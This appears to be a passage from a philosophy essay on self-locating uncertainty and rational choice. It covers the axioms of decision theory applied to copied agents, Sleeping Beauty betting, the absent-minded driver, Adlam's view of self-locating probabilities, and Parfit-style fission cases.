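Shaw (2013), in *De se belief and rational choice*, also argues that standard decision theory fails in some cases of self-locating uncertainty, and that the rational choice can be independent of self-locating beliefs. Price argues similarly that if an agent's utilities depend on how her successors on several branches fare, it does not matter which of them she takes herself to be, just as a parent who cares about several children does not need to pretend to be one of them.

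Perhaps the copies could turn their self-locating uncertainty into ordinary uncertainty. *Against Self-Location* (2024) reserves the term "pure self-locating uncertainty" for cases in which everything an outsider could use to identify the people is settled, and the only question is which of them one is. If a copy instead identifies herself by her position, as "the person in the left-hand room", she can ask whether that person is the original. This question is about which of two possible worlds is actual, and Independence was designed for such questions. But in both worlds, C gives one person vaccine A and the other vaccine B. She still can't treat "the person on the left gets A" and "the person on the left gets B" as complete outcomes, so the mistake isn't specific to the word "I".

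We can use global outcomes without difficulty here because the copies want the same thing. In another of Dai's examples from 2002, two prisoners with no memory of who they are must each cooperate or defect. Both serve one year if both cooperate and five if both defect. If only one defects, the defector serves three months and the other serves ten years. A prisoner who expects the other to cooperate can serve three months instead of a year by defecting, whichever of the two she is. To explain why this appeals to a selfish prisoner, we have to say which sentence is hers.

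Dai later developed updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy for all the situations it may face. *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* includes uncertainty about one's location among the problems that led to the theory. Dai removed words like "I" and "here" from the theory. But in a March 2024 comment on the vaccine post, he wrote that human beings plausibly have values that depend on such words, and that translating those values may not be straightforward.

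### Room numbers and erased memories

In one of the first replies, a commenter called cousin_it questioned whether copying had anything to do with the problem and restated it as an experiment with two strangers in separate rooms. Each has buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number". Neither knows either room number, but the experimenters promise that the numbers differ. If the strangers press buttons that stand for different numbers, each gets $100, and otherwise they get nothing. Both should press "my room number", and cousin_it couldn't see what was interesting about that.

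Dai replied that game theory gives the right answer because it accounts for how the players' choices combine, and that the probability of being in room 1 plays no part in the solution. He had been criticising treating uncertainty about one's location like any other uncertainty and then maximising expected utility. The exchange narrows his point considerably, because strangers in numbered rooms produce the same pattern as Anna's copies, so copying can't be what makes Independence fail. In both cases, a second person's outcome is actual and matters to the result.

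Another commenter argued that the apparent breach comes from miscalculating a probability. In the commenter's game, someone enters a room twice and forgets the first visit before the second. Button X pays $100 with probability p each time she presses it. Button Y pays $150 with probability p, but only if it hasn't paid already. Since she can't tell the visits apart, she presses the same button on both. X is worth 2p × $100 on average, and Y is worth (2p − p²) × $150, so Y is better only when p is below 2/3. At p = 0.9, X is worth $180 and Y $148.50. It looks as if she prefers $150 to $100 but prefers a 90% chance of $100 to a 90% chance of $150.

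She satisfies Independence when the chances are calculated correctly. Y never offered a 90% chance of the prize on each visit. On a visit that is equally likely to be her first or her second, the prize is still available with probability 1 − p/2, which is 0.55 when p is 0.9. Her chance of winning it on that visit is therefore 0.9 × 0.55, or about 50%.

This led someone to ask why Dai had written about uncertainty over location when the game seemed to be about amnesia. One answer was that erasing a memory is a standard way of putting the same mind into two situations. Another was that two people who don't know which of them goes first could play the same game. That seems right, and the vaccine case doesn't involve a forgotten visit anyway. No probability of being the original would make the local calculation give the right answer in the vaccine case.

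### Whether the other copy will press C

The table of results assumed that both copies press the same button. In 2024 a commenter observed that "A or B, whichever the other copy doesn't get" is a different prospect from "A or B". Dai agreed, and suspected that in 2009 he had been assuming *causal decision theory*, which has an agent consider only what her act would cause. On that theory, he thought, pressing C produces only a 50% chance of getting A and a 50% chance of getting B. *Evidential decision theory* also lets her consider what her act is evidence for, and pressing C is strong evidence that the other copy does too. He now thought that the vaccine example counted against causal decision theory more than against Independence, but that the argument from physical interaction might still work.

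Dai probably conceded too much. Causal decision theory allows Anna to care which vaccine the other copy gets, even though it forbids her to treat her own choice as a way of influencing the other copy's. Suppose she expects the other copy to press C, and let q be the probability that she herself is the original.

- If she presses A, the copies get different vaccines if she is the original and the same one if she is the clone. The chance of success is q + ½(1−q).
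- If she presses B, it is the other way round, and the chance is ½q + (1−q).
- If she presses C, the chance is 1.

At q = 1/2, A and B both give 3/4. C is better than either unless q is 0 or 1. In those two cases, she knows who she is, and C does the same as one of the other buttons. A causal decision theorist can therefore press C and satisfy Independence.

She has a different problem, because the theory doesn't lead her to expect the other copy to pick C. If she expects the other to pick A or B by tossing a coin, each of the three buttons gives a 3/4 chance of success, so she has no reason to prefer C. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) avoids this by treating the decisions of identical copies as linked, so that one copy can't accept an offer while the other rejects it. Armstrong grants that a causal decision theorist may object that this covertly relies on evidential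 decision theory, but he replies that any agent would want her future copies to reason this way.

A better theory of self-locating belief cannot always make up for the missing link either. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that, in at least one decision problem, causal decision theory cannot recommend the policy that is best in advance under any such theory that meets two modest conditions. The conditions are that an agent must take seriously the possibility of being any exact copy that might exist, and must not believe in situations that have no chance of arising. The vaccine case is easier, because two copies who both expect C have no reason to press anything else.

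### Trade between possible worlds

The commenter Vladimir Nesov thought Dai had been too cautious. In his view, independence is only an approximation even for ordinary uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can trade with one another. In an example from the thread, a fair coin decides which of two agents will exist. Each could produce, say, 10 units of what it values or 30 units of what the other values. If each would serve itself, the expected amount of what each agent values, before the toss, is ½ × 10 = 5 units. If each would serve the other, it is ½ × 30 = 15. Both therefore do better by agreeing to serve each other, even though they can never meet.

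A sceptic replied that this was a prisoner's dilemma spread over two worlds, and that nobody had explained what would make the agents cooperate. The proposal does depend on each agent being able to tell whether the other would have kept the bargain. But even if they can, the example doesn't show that Independence fails. The figure of 15 is a probability multiplied by a value, and we could add what happens in the other world in the same way. The example shows at most that a decision in one world can be linked to a decision in another, so that we should evaluate the agents' strategies together. In the vaccine case, there is no weighted sum over the two copies, even if we evaluate the strategies together.

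### The other copy and the other side of the coin

Replacing button C with a coin makes Anna's choice directly comparable to the mother's. Each copy has a 50% chance of A if one toss decides which vaccine both copies get, if each copy tosses her own coin, or if both press C.

| How the copies get their vaccines | Each copy's chance of getting A | Chance that at least one is immune |
|---|---|---|
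| One toss for both | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A separate toss for each | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Button C | 1/2 | 1 |

The local description {½A, ½B} fits all three rows, so it leaves out what Anna cares about. In the first row, the halves are probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, and she is indifferent between that toss and pressing A or B, as Independence requires. In the last row, both outcomes occur.

Dai's example misapplies Independence rather than showing that it fails, because it treats what happens to one copy as an alternative to what happens to the other. Independence holds once the alternatives are global outcomes. This also works for physical interaction, since "one press destroys the money and a later press finds the box empty" is itself a global outcome. Dai is still right that a 50% belief about which copy one is doesn't by itself justify treating the copies' outcomes as a lottery.

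The mother also needed a fuller description of the outcome, but hers was more controversial. If the coin lands heads, Benjamin's treat exists nowhere, and her description has to include that he might have won it. People who think that only what actually happens can matter will reject that addition. They have no such reason to reject Anna's, because the other copy actually gets the vaccine. Anna also doesn't need to value fairness. She prefers C because it gives her a better chance of what she already wanted.

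Her global outcomes also avoid the problem that the mother's outcomes caused for Savage's theorem, which requires constant acts, or acts that have the same outcome in every state. Button C is a constant act because it gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone, whichever vaccine works.

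## Bets by duplicated sleepers

The copies choosing between vaccines did not have to work out which of them was the original. That question is harder to ignore when a coin toss decides how many people wake, because being awake may then seem to be evidence about how the coin landed.

Suppose a machine scans Anna in the evening and builds new bodies overnight, and her old body doesn't survive. If a fair coin lands heads, one person wakes in either the left or the right of two identical rooms, with an equal chance of each. If it lands tails, two copies wake, one in each room. Nobody who wakes can tell which room she is in or how the coin landed. An experimenter offers everyone who wakes a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should someone who wakes be willing to pay for it?

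This is a form of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the usual version, one woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget the first waking before the second. Philosophers mostly argue about how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake and so has learned nothing. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. Counting cases doesn't settle the matter, because if the experiment were repeated many times, the coin would land heads in about half the runs, but only about a third of the wakings would follow heads. The argument has gone on for a quarter of a century, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfers.

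It seems that a halfer should pay up to 50p for the coupon and a thirder up to 67p. But the thirder's price seems to violate diachronic consistency, which requires an agent's preferences to agree with those of her successors about the choices they will face. In the evening, Anna thinks tails has a probability of 1/2, so she would pay no more than 50p for a coupon like this. If her copies pay 60p in the morning, her preferences seem to have changed overnight although she has learned nothing unexpected.

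### Pricing the coupon

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) works out the price without asking how confident anyone should be on waking. He uses only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, the fact that identical copies will make the same choice, and what the copies care about. Assume that an extra pound is always worth the same to Anna, and let x be the price.

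If she cares about the *total* of all her copies' winnings, buying costs her x on heads, when there is one buyer, and brings in 2(1 − x) on tails, when there are two. The expected gain is

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive as long as x is below £2/3. If she cares about the *average* winnings of the copies who exist, the second buyer adds nothing, and the expected gain is

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x.

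Her highest price is then £1/2. So two people who agree about everything that will happen may pay different prices, the same ones we expected from a thirder and a halfer.

This also removes the apparent inconsistency. In the evening, Anna was pricing a single coupon, whereas a copy who decides to buy in the morning is in effect adopting a policy of buying one coupon on heads and two on tails. If Anna cares about the total, she would already have approved of that policy in the evening at any price below 67p. Her preferences only seemed to change because "buy the coupon" didn't specify how many coupons her copies would buy between them.

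If Anna goes by the average, whether the coupon is a good buy oddly depends on how many bystanders she includes. Suppose she averages over her copies and n other people, none of whom bets. Her expected gain is then ½ × (−x)/(1 + n) + ½ × 2(1 − x)/(2 + n), so her highest price is £2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n). This is 50p with no bystanders and about 65p with ten, and it approaches 67p as n grows. Armstrong compares this to a familiar difficulty for halfers, who have to say which people a sleeper should count as people she might have been, and whose probabilities can shift when they enlarge that group.

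### Copies who care only about themselves

Armstrong finds that selfishness is harder to define for copies than altruism is. Even a selfish person cares about her future self, and there is more than one way to decide who that is.

If the copy in the left-hand room is *physically* selfish, she cares only about the person with her own body. If only the right-hand body had been built, nothing that happened to its owner would have mattered to her. If she is *psychologically* selfish, she cares about whoever wakes on heads, since that person has her mind, but on tails she doesn't care about the other copy.

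| | Chance | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she wakes | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, and the other body wakes instead | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, and both wake | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

The physically selfish copy expects to gain ½ − ¾x, so she pays up to £2/3. The psychologically selfish copy expects to gain ½ − x, so she pays up to £1/2.

A thirder may suspect that the second row contains a hidden probability. Whoever is deciding whether to buy is awake, so she might discard the row in which she never existed. The physically selfish copy's two remaining chances, 1/4 and 1/2, then rescale to 1/3 and 2/3, which are the thirder's beliefs. Armstrong thinks we should instead start from what an agent cares about and infer from that which future people count as her.

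### What the theory assumes

Armstrong needs up to three principles. The first, a version of diachronic consistency, is that an agent can commit herself to a later decision unless her successor forgets the commitment or wants something else. Anna can therefore work out in the evening what her copies should pay and rely on them to pay it. The second is that the history of a choice doesn't matter if the agents, options, consequences and probabilities are the same. This means the prices also hold for copies whom a machine creates from nothing, with no earlier Anna to make a plan.

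Selfish copies need a third principle, because they want different things and the first principle doesn't cover them. Under this third principle, agents should decide alike in any two situations with the same possible joint decisions and the same utilities for each agent. The psychologically selfish copy has the same utilities as someone who cares about the average, so she should pay the same price. The principle assumes the copies' decisions are linked, so the causal decision theorist's objection from the vaccine case also applies.

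Armstrong answers that some beliefs about such links are self-fulfilling. Two identical copies with the same belief about whether they will choose alike will reason from it to the same choice, so the belief that they will choose alike comes true, and the belief that they will choose differently turns out false. Under his *anthropic decision theory*, an agent looks for self-fulfilling links with anyone willing to do the same, and then maximises expected utility given those links. He claims less for the theory when the agents aren't identical, because they may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating.

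### One price, several explanations

If a copy pays 60p, we can't conclude that she is a thirder, because her price depends both on how confident she is of tails and on whether she takes the other copy's purchase into account.

| | Considers only her own coupon | Considers both copies' coupons |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer (tails has probability 1/2) | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| Thirder (tails has probability 2/3) | £2/3 | £4/5 |

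A thirder who considers only her own coupon expects to gain ⅔(1 − x) − ⅓x = ⅔ − x. A halfer who thinks of herself as buying for both copies expects the same total gain as Anna did in the evening, 1 − 3x/2. Both will pay up to £2/3 for a coupon. As Armstrong puts it, a halfer who follows evidential decision theory generally makes the same decisions as a thirder who follows causal decision theory, so we can't deduce either the sleeper's probabilities or her decision theory from what she does.

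The bottom right-hand price is a mistake by Anna's own standards. That thirder buys at 75p, although this policy has an expected loss of 12.5p when assessed in the evening. She counts the second copy twice, once in her probability and again in the winnings.

Thirders have tried to show that halfers make a mistake too. The following bet has the same structure as one in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). Each time the sleeper wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer who considers only the present bet accepts, because she expects to gain 5 cents. But if one person wakes twice on tails, she loses $1 twice, and her expected result is ½ × $1.10 − ½ × $2, a loss of 45 cents.

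This is a good argument against a halfer who has only one bank account and ignores her other waking, but it is weaker against copies. On tails, two people lose a dollar each, and whether that is as bad as one person losing two dollars depends on how much the two care about each other. If Anna averages over the copies, her expected result is still a gain of 5 cents. Armstrong makes the same criticism of betting arguments for the thirder position in general, saying they assume something about how much the copies value one another.

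He therefore suspects that some disagreements about probability are really disagreements about preferences. In a puzzle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physicists are about to find out which. A philosopher who reasons as a thirder says the larger universe is almost certain and offers to bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one. These odds sound absurd, but they make sense if there is one such philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion in the large one, and each wants to maximise their combined winnings. A win in the large universe is then a win for a trillion trillion people, so the bet doesn't require any strange confidence about physics. A philosopher who cares only about his own winnings, in the psychological sense, would bet at even odds.

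This explains the bets, but someone could still ask the philosopher which universe he thinks he is in, with no money at stake. Armstrong deliberately leaves that question unanswered.

### The driver who forgets his exits

Copies can't remember each other's choices, and a person with a bad memory may not remember his own. Piccione and Rubinstein's main example is a man planning his drive home from a bar. If he leaves the motorway at the first exit, he ends up in a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second exit leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

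If he plans always to exit, he gets 0, and if he plans never to, he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. Let p be the probability with which he drives on at each exit. He reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Now he arrives at an exit. Under his plan, he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so he believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. He reviews his plan and asks which p would be best from here on. If he is at the first exit, the rest of the journey is worth 4p − 3p² as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. On average, that is

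3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

The best p is now 1/3, and by this calculation changing to it raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. Yet he has learned nothing he didn't expect, since he was certain to reach an exit, and he still wants to get home as much as he did. If he always drove on with a probability of only 1/3, his average payoff would be 1 instead of 4/3.

Part of the trouble is that he has changed p at both exits but kept a belief that was correct only for the old p. The only p that remains best when the belief matches it is 4/9, which means exiting with probability 5/9. It is worth about 1.19, which is less than the plan he made in the bar.

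Suppose instead that he assumes he is choosing only at the exit in front of him and follows the plan at the other one. Exiting gets him 4 only if this is the second exit, so it is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he drives on from the first exit, he can expect ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2, and from the second he gets 1. Driving on is therefore also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

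Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, conclude that there is no paradox. They think the only correct way for the driver to reason at an exit is to hold fixed what he does at the other one, because he can't act at an exit where he isn't. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein call this assumption plausible but not compulsory. The driver knows he will be in exactly the same state of mind at the other exit, so it is strange for him to treat a change of mind at this exit as no evidence about what he does at the other.

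This way of reasoning also fails if the driver can't randomize. Never exiting is then the best plan, but a driver who follows it thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit. Exiting just this once is worth ½ × 4 = 2 to him, and driving on is worth only 1. The reasoning also rules out always exiting, because a driver who always exits must be at the first exit, where he should drive on. Wei Dai points this out in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, and asks why the driver shouldn't just remember his plan, or work it out again, and carry it out.

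### States that depend on the act

Piccione and Rubinstein agree that the driver should keep to his plan, but they have no settled view of what is wrong with the other reasoning. One explanation they consider is that it misuses Savage's theory, which requires states to be outside the agent's control. Being at the second exit doesn't meet this requirement, because the driver gets there only by driving on at the first, and he makes both choices in the same way. So he can't treat the two exits as states and compare exiting with driving on in each. The sure-thing principle doesn't apply to that comparison, and violating it there would not make him irrational.

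Savage's axioms still apply to the driver. Dai treats complete policies as the acts, and the random numbers the driver will draw at the two exits as the states. Those numbers don't depend on his policy, each policy has a definite result for each pair of numbers, and the best policy is to exit on a third of the possible numbers. As with the vaccines, the axioms apply once the acts and outcomes cover every person or occasion the choice affects. Applying them to Anna's coupon is even easier, because the coin lands the same way whether or not her copies buy.

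Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, also favours reformulating the problem, but he replaces the driver with two agents. Each is equally likely to act first and takes the other's behaviour as given. This setup describes copies quite well. Piccione and Rubinstein object that it describes a different problem from the driver's. If one agent always exited and the other always drove on, the average payoff would be 2, which is more than any plan can give a single forgetful driver.

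The driver's beliefs and his way of deciding are connected, as they were with the coupon. His belief of 3/5 is a thirder's, because it gives every visit to an exit the same weight, and when deciding he considered only his present choice. A halfer would divide the probability of each complete journey equally among the exits on it, and so would give probability 2/3 to being at the first. If he then considered only his present choice, driving on would be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would abandon the plan. If he instead compared complete policies, he would keep to the plan of driving on with probability 2/3, because being at an exit doesn't change the probability he gives to any complete journey, and so every policy is worth what it was worth in the bar.

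In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study whether causal decision theorists can always reach the best plan by adopting suitable beliefs about where they are. They begin with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box contains $1,000. A causal decision theorist usually takes both boxes, since her choice can't change what is in them. But suppose she thinks it 50% likely that she is a simulation the predictor is running to make its prediction. If she is, taking only the closed box causes the predictor to fill it. Taking only that box is therefore better in expectation by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

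They prove that this approach works for a wide range of problems. If the behaviour of the predictor, or of a similar agent, changes smoothly with the agent's own policy, there are self-locating beliefs under which causal decision theory permits the best policy. The impossibility result mentioned in the discussion of the vaccines arises when that behaviour can jump. The beliefs can be peculiar. In one example, a woman whose twin reasons much as she does should be only 1/7 confident that she is herself, and 6/7 confident that she is one of six simulations run by her twin, even though she may have no evidence that her twin runs any. These beliefs are chosen so that she makes the right decisions, which raises the question of whether they are really beliefs.

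### Adlam's argument

In *Against Self-Location*, the philosopher Emily Adlam argues that practical rationality can't determine how confident a person should be that she is one copy rather than another. She adapts an example the philosopher David Albert devised for quantum branches. A machine makes five copies of someone and keeps them in comas for a year. It assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random and feeds each in proportion to her number, so they wake with very different weights. Each copy has to bet on her number before she can look at herself.

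If the copies want as many of the five as possible to win, they should all bet on 1, because two of them have that number. Someone who thought she was equally likely to be any of the five would bet the same way. But the copies might instead care about each copy in proportion to her weight. If the copy with number 10 weighs more than both copies with number 1 together, they should then all bet on 10, as if each thought she was probably the heaviest. This preference doesn't involve a mistake about the facts, and Adlam sees no rule of rationality that forbids it.

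The argument generalises to the case where the copies care about each copy i with weight cᵢ, and so want to maximise the weighted sum of their winnings. The "probabilities" that serve this aim are the weights, rescaled to add up to 1. Adlam concludes that in practice, self-locating probabilities are something like the caring measure that Greaves proposed for quantum branches. The only constraint is that no weight may be negative, since otherwise the copies would accept bets on which they were all sure to lose.

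With ordinary probabilities, a gambler who has decided to win as much money as possible still has to find out how often the die lands six, but copies who have decided whom to care about have nothing left to find out. They can't repeat the experiment to see how often a particular copy turns out to be the heaviest, because they would need a way to identify her in each run, and the question would then be an ordinary one about what happens to that person.

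The copying case also differs from the weather example, in which we could describe Anna either as thinking rain more likely or as caring more about what she gets on wet days. She could keep a record of the rain, but she couldn't learn from any record which copy she is *likely* to be.

Adlam's conclusion concerns only the division of probability between people in the same world. It allows Anna's copies to divide the probability of tails between the left-hand and right-hand rooms as they please, but not to believe whatever they like about the coin. Adlam doesn't discuss Sleeping Beauty at length, but thinks her view supports the "double halfers", who keep a probability of 1/2 for heads even after learning which waking this is.

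### Beliefs that answer to evidence

Someone who thinks that self-locating beliefs should be based on evidence can accept all of this about betting, because people have beliefs in order to be right as well as to win money. If one of the five copies has just bet on 10 and is asked which number she expects to find, she could reasonably say, "Probably 1, since two of us have it, but I would rather the heavy one had the money." A belief doesn't become more accurate because the believer weighs more. If we count each copy's guess once, "1" is right twice as often as "10".

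This is the best reply to Adlam, and it also meets the demand in *Against Many Worlds* (2026) that any constraint on self-locating probabilities should follow from a stated epistemic goal. Adlam considers a version of this reply and allows that rationality might limit our epistemic goals more than our practical ones. She answers that the probabilities would still follow directly from the goal, so no experiment could test them. That seems to concede the main point. If there is a good reason to count every believer once, then self-locating beliefs have to meet a standard that concern for copies does not have to meet, whether or not an experiment could test them.

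Adlam must therefore deny that there is such a reason, and she does. We could just as well divide the possibilities by kilogram as by person. We treat the six sides of a die as equally likely because of how people throw dice, and we stop if we find that the die is weighted. But no process assigns Anna to one body rather than another, so equal probabilities would not reflect anything.

The philosopher Adam Elga has an argument for equal probabilities that doesn't rely on any such process. Al and a duplicate are asleep. Someone tosses a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and both of them wake whatever the result. Let a be the probability that one of them gives to being Al. Now consider a second case, in which only Al wakes on heads and only the duplicate on tails. Whoever wakes there should surely think that heads has a probability of 10%. Elga holds that someone in the first case should think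 the same if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. This requires that

0.1a / [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)] = 0.1,

and the only solution is a = 1/2.

Adlam replies that the extra information turns a question about which person one is into an ordinary question about which world is actual. If the value of a is arbitrary, so is the fraction on the left, and we can't assume that it equals what he should believe after learning the information. We normally expect a person's probability for something, given some information, to be the one she would adopt on learning it. Adlam's reply is consistent, but it requires giving up this expectation. Someone who wasn't already convinced that a is arbitrary could treat this as a reason to think it isn't. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) takes a middle position, on which it is reasonable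 to give duplicates equal probabilities, although Elga's proof doesn't compel anyone to.

Other work on the accuracy of self-locating beliefs doesn't decide the issue. Schwarz, in *Dynamic rationality*, reports a rule for revising such beliefs that uniquely maximises their expected accuracy, but the rule needs some beliefs to start from. According to *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026), nearly all our beliefs would be self-locating if the world branches. If so, there is a more general worry, because anyone who accepts branching and says that self-locating beliefs are only a way of caring must say the same of beliefs about tomorrow's weather, which is hard to accept. Adlam draws the opposite lesson, that self-locating probabilities can't be used to confirm the Everett interpretation.

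### Telling belief from concern

Suppose two copies are certain to exist, one in a left-hand room and one in a right-hand room. If a selfish copy who is 70% confident that she is on the left can send £1 to the left-hand room or some other sum to the right-hand room, she will choose the left unless the right would get more than about £2.33. A copy who cares about both people, but gives the one on the left a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3, will make the same choice. The two will agree about every other choice in which the value of the result is a weighted sum of what the two people get, so no one could tell from any series of such choices whether a copy's 0.7 is her confidence that she is on the left or the weight she gives to the person there.

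The choice of vaccine can distinguish a selfish copy from one who wants at least one of the copies to be immune. The selfish copy won't pay a penny extra to press C, whichever copy she thinks she is, but the other will.

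## A copy sent to do an unpleasant task

Suppose Anna has to clean up a chemical spill, which will be miserable and somewhat dangerous. She uses a machine to copy herself overnight, so that one of the two people who wake can do the cleaning while the other stays at home. In the evening she cares equally about both and thinks the plan is good. In the morning, the copy who finds a protective suit beside her bed cares only about herself and would rather not clean up the spill.

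Anna and the worker now disagree about what the worker should do. Diachronic consistency rules out some disagreements of this kind, but it is not obvious that rationality should rule them out.

### Prudence with two successors

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for caring about both successors. *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics* (Noonan, 2023) sets it out using brain surgery. If a surgeon transplants one half of Anna's brain into a new head and destroys the other half, philosophers who explain personal identity by psychological continuity say that Anna survives. If the surgeon transplants both halves, two people wake with equally good claims to be Anna. They can't both be her, so on this view neither is, and Anna has ceased to exist.

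Yet it would be absurd for Anna to have one half destroyed to save her life. It would be just as absurd to choose the double transplant to escape torture if everyone who woke would be tortured. Parfit concluded that Anna fundamentally cares that there will be people psychologically continuous with her and that their lives will go well, not that she herself will continue to exist.

Parfit called this link Relation R. *Can you be selfish without a self?*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, defines it as the degree to which two selves are psychologically connected and continuous. A companion set, *Never forget where you came from*, distinguishes a Moderate View, on which Relation R justifies special concern for one's future selves, from an Extreme View, on which nothing does. On the Moderate View, Anna should care equally about her copies, since she is related to both in the same way. But in the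 morning each copy has her own future and is linked to the other's only through their shared past. Each may then reasonably have special concern only for herself, even though her principles have not changed.

*Fissioning in prospect and retrospect* (2010) describes a choice much like Anna's. Someone can divide into Lefty, who will have a long and flourishing life, and Righty, who will go through something moderately unpleasant and die immediately afterwards. On David Lewis's view, two people overlap before the division and separate afterwards. On one reading of this view, the chooser should anticipate a 50% chance of being Righty. That would be a terrible risk, and having all the experiences in a single long life would be much better. The post rejects this reasoning. It seems right to do so, because the chooser knows that there will be one long life and one short one, and it is hard to see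 what the 50% could be a chance of.

Jacob Ross argued in "Divided We Fall" (2014) that self-interest has implausible consequences in such cases, even for people who deny that division is death. In his example, as Noonan reports it, Clive has been tortured all his life. One operation would leave a single person, who would be tortured for ten more years. Another would divide Clive in two, and a coin toss would decide which of the two was tortured for ten years and which for nine. Clive seems to have no important reason to divide, since that would only add a second wretched life. But each of the two could expect 9.5 years of torture instead of ten, so if Clive fundamentally cares about his own future, he seems to have a reason to divide.

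Noonan replies on behalf of Lewis's view, on which two people were there all along if Clive divides. He argues that before the operation, neither could single himself out by thinking "I". Each knew that one of them would suffer for ten years and the other for nine, but neither could ask which he would be, so neither expected 9.5 years. This reply depends on a disputed claim about what people can think. Someone who cares about both successors can reply more simply that dividing brings 19 years of torture instead of ten. The figure of 9.5 is correct as an average per life but leaves out that there are two lives. There is no settled way to count lives when judging self-interest, because ordinary cases involve only one.

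Noonan allows that one successor may have a selfish reason to be glad of a division afterwards, even though nobody had any reason to choose it. A successor with nine years of suffering ahead of him can truthfully think that he would have suffered for ten if there had been no division.

### The axiom and two buttons

By the time that successor is glad, the choice is over. Diachronic consistency concerns choices that successors can still make. Let S be an act that leaves an agent with several successors, and suppose that each successor i can then do either aᵢ or bᵢ. In Wallace's version, restated for successors in general, the axiom has two parts:

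1. If every successor the agent cares about finds aᵢ at least as good as bᵢ, the agent must find S followed by all the aᵢ at least as good as S followed by all the bᵢ.
2. If at least one of those successors also strictly prefers aᵢ to bᵢ, the agent must strictly prefer S followed by all the aᵢ.

Now suppose Anna's copies wake in separate rooms. Each room has a button that gives the copy who presses it $1 and takes $3 from the other copy. Each copy cares only about her own money.

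| | The other copy presses | The other copy doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| She presses | −$2 | +$1 |
| She doesn't press | −$3 | $0 |

Each copy is $1 better off if she presses her button, whatever the other does. But if both press, each ends up $2 poorer than if neither had. Anna foresees this in the evening, and since she cares about both copies, she would give up any amount less than $2 of each copy's money to have someone disable the buttons.

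Anna seems to violate the axiom. Each copy prefers pressing her button to leaving it alone, so Anna should prefer a night of copying followed by two presses to the same night followed by no presses, but she prefers the opposite.

But both copies agree with Anna in preferring no presses to two. Each copy favors pressing her own button only when the other's choice is held fixed. They disagree about the result in which only the left-hand copy presses, which gives her $1 and costs the other copy $3. The axiom requires nothing of Anna in that case, because it applies only when none of her successors objects.

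Wallace did not need to distinguish a successor's own act from the complete result, because people in different branches can't take money from each other. Copies can, so the axiom applies to them only when we describe what happens to both, as with the vaccines. Under that description, Anna satisfies the axiom. Her willingness to pay doesn't show that she is irrational either. The copies were recently one person, but they now have an ordinary conflict of interest, and two strangers in the same rooms would also pay to have the buttons disabled.

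### Copies who expect to choose alike

Strangers may have little idea what the other will do, but a copy's own thinking is good evidence of what the other copy will do. Let r be her probability that the other copy will make the same choice as she does. If she treats her own choice as evidence, pressing is worth 1 − 3r dollars to her, and not pressing is worth −3(1 − r). Not pressing is better when r is above 2/3. If she is certain that they will choose alike, she expects to lose $2 by pressing and nothing by not pressing, so she leaves the button alone even though she is entirely selfish.

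A causal decision theorist presses anyway, because her choice doesn't influence the other copy's. According to causal decision theory, Anna was right to want the buttons disabled. If the copies instead follow Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which treats their decisions as linked, Anna doesn't need to pay anyone.

*Another attempt to explain UDT* summarizes the idea behind Dai's updateless decision theory as "You're all your copies at once." This works well for the buttons, because the copies face the same choice and neither has a special role. It is harder to apply to the spill, because the worker knows she is the one with the suit, and the copy at home has no similar decision to make. They could both follow a policy such as "clean up if you wake beside the suit", but the worker would then need a reason to carry it out when she would now like to abandon it.

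### Why an agent might need to agree with herself

Wallace argues that without diachronic consistency there would be no agents at all. Actions take time to carry out, and goals take longer to achieve, so a person whose preferences didn't stay consistent for that long couldn't deliberately do anything. Even forming a plan with several steps assumes that she will treat the later decisions as her own. This counts against the view, which philosophers sometimes take, that a person is a series of momentary selves, each with its own preferences.

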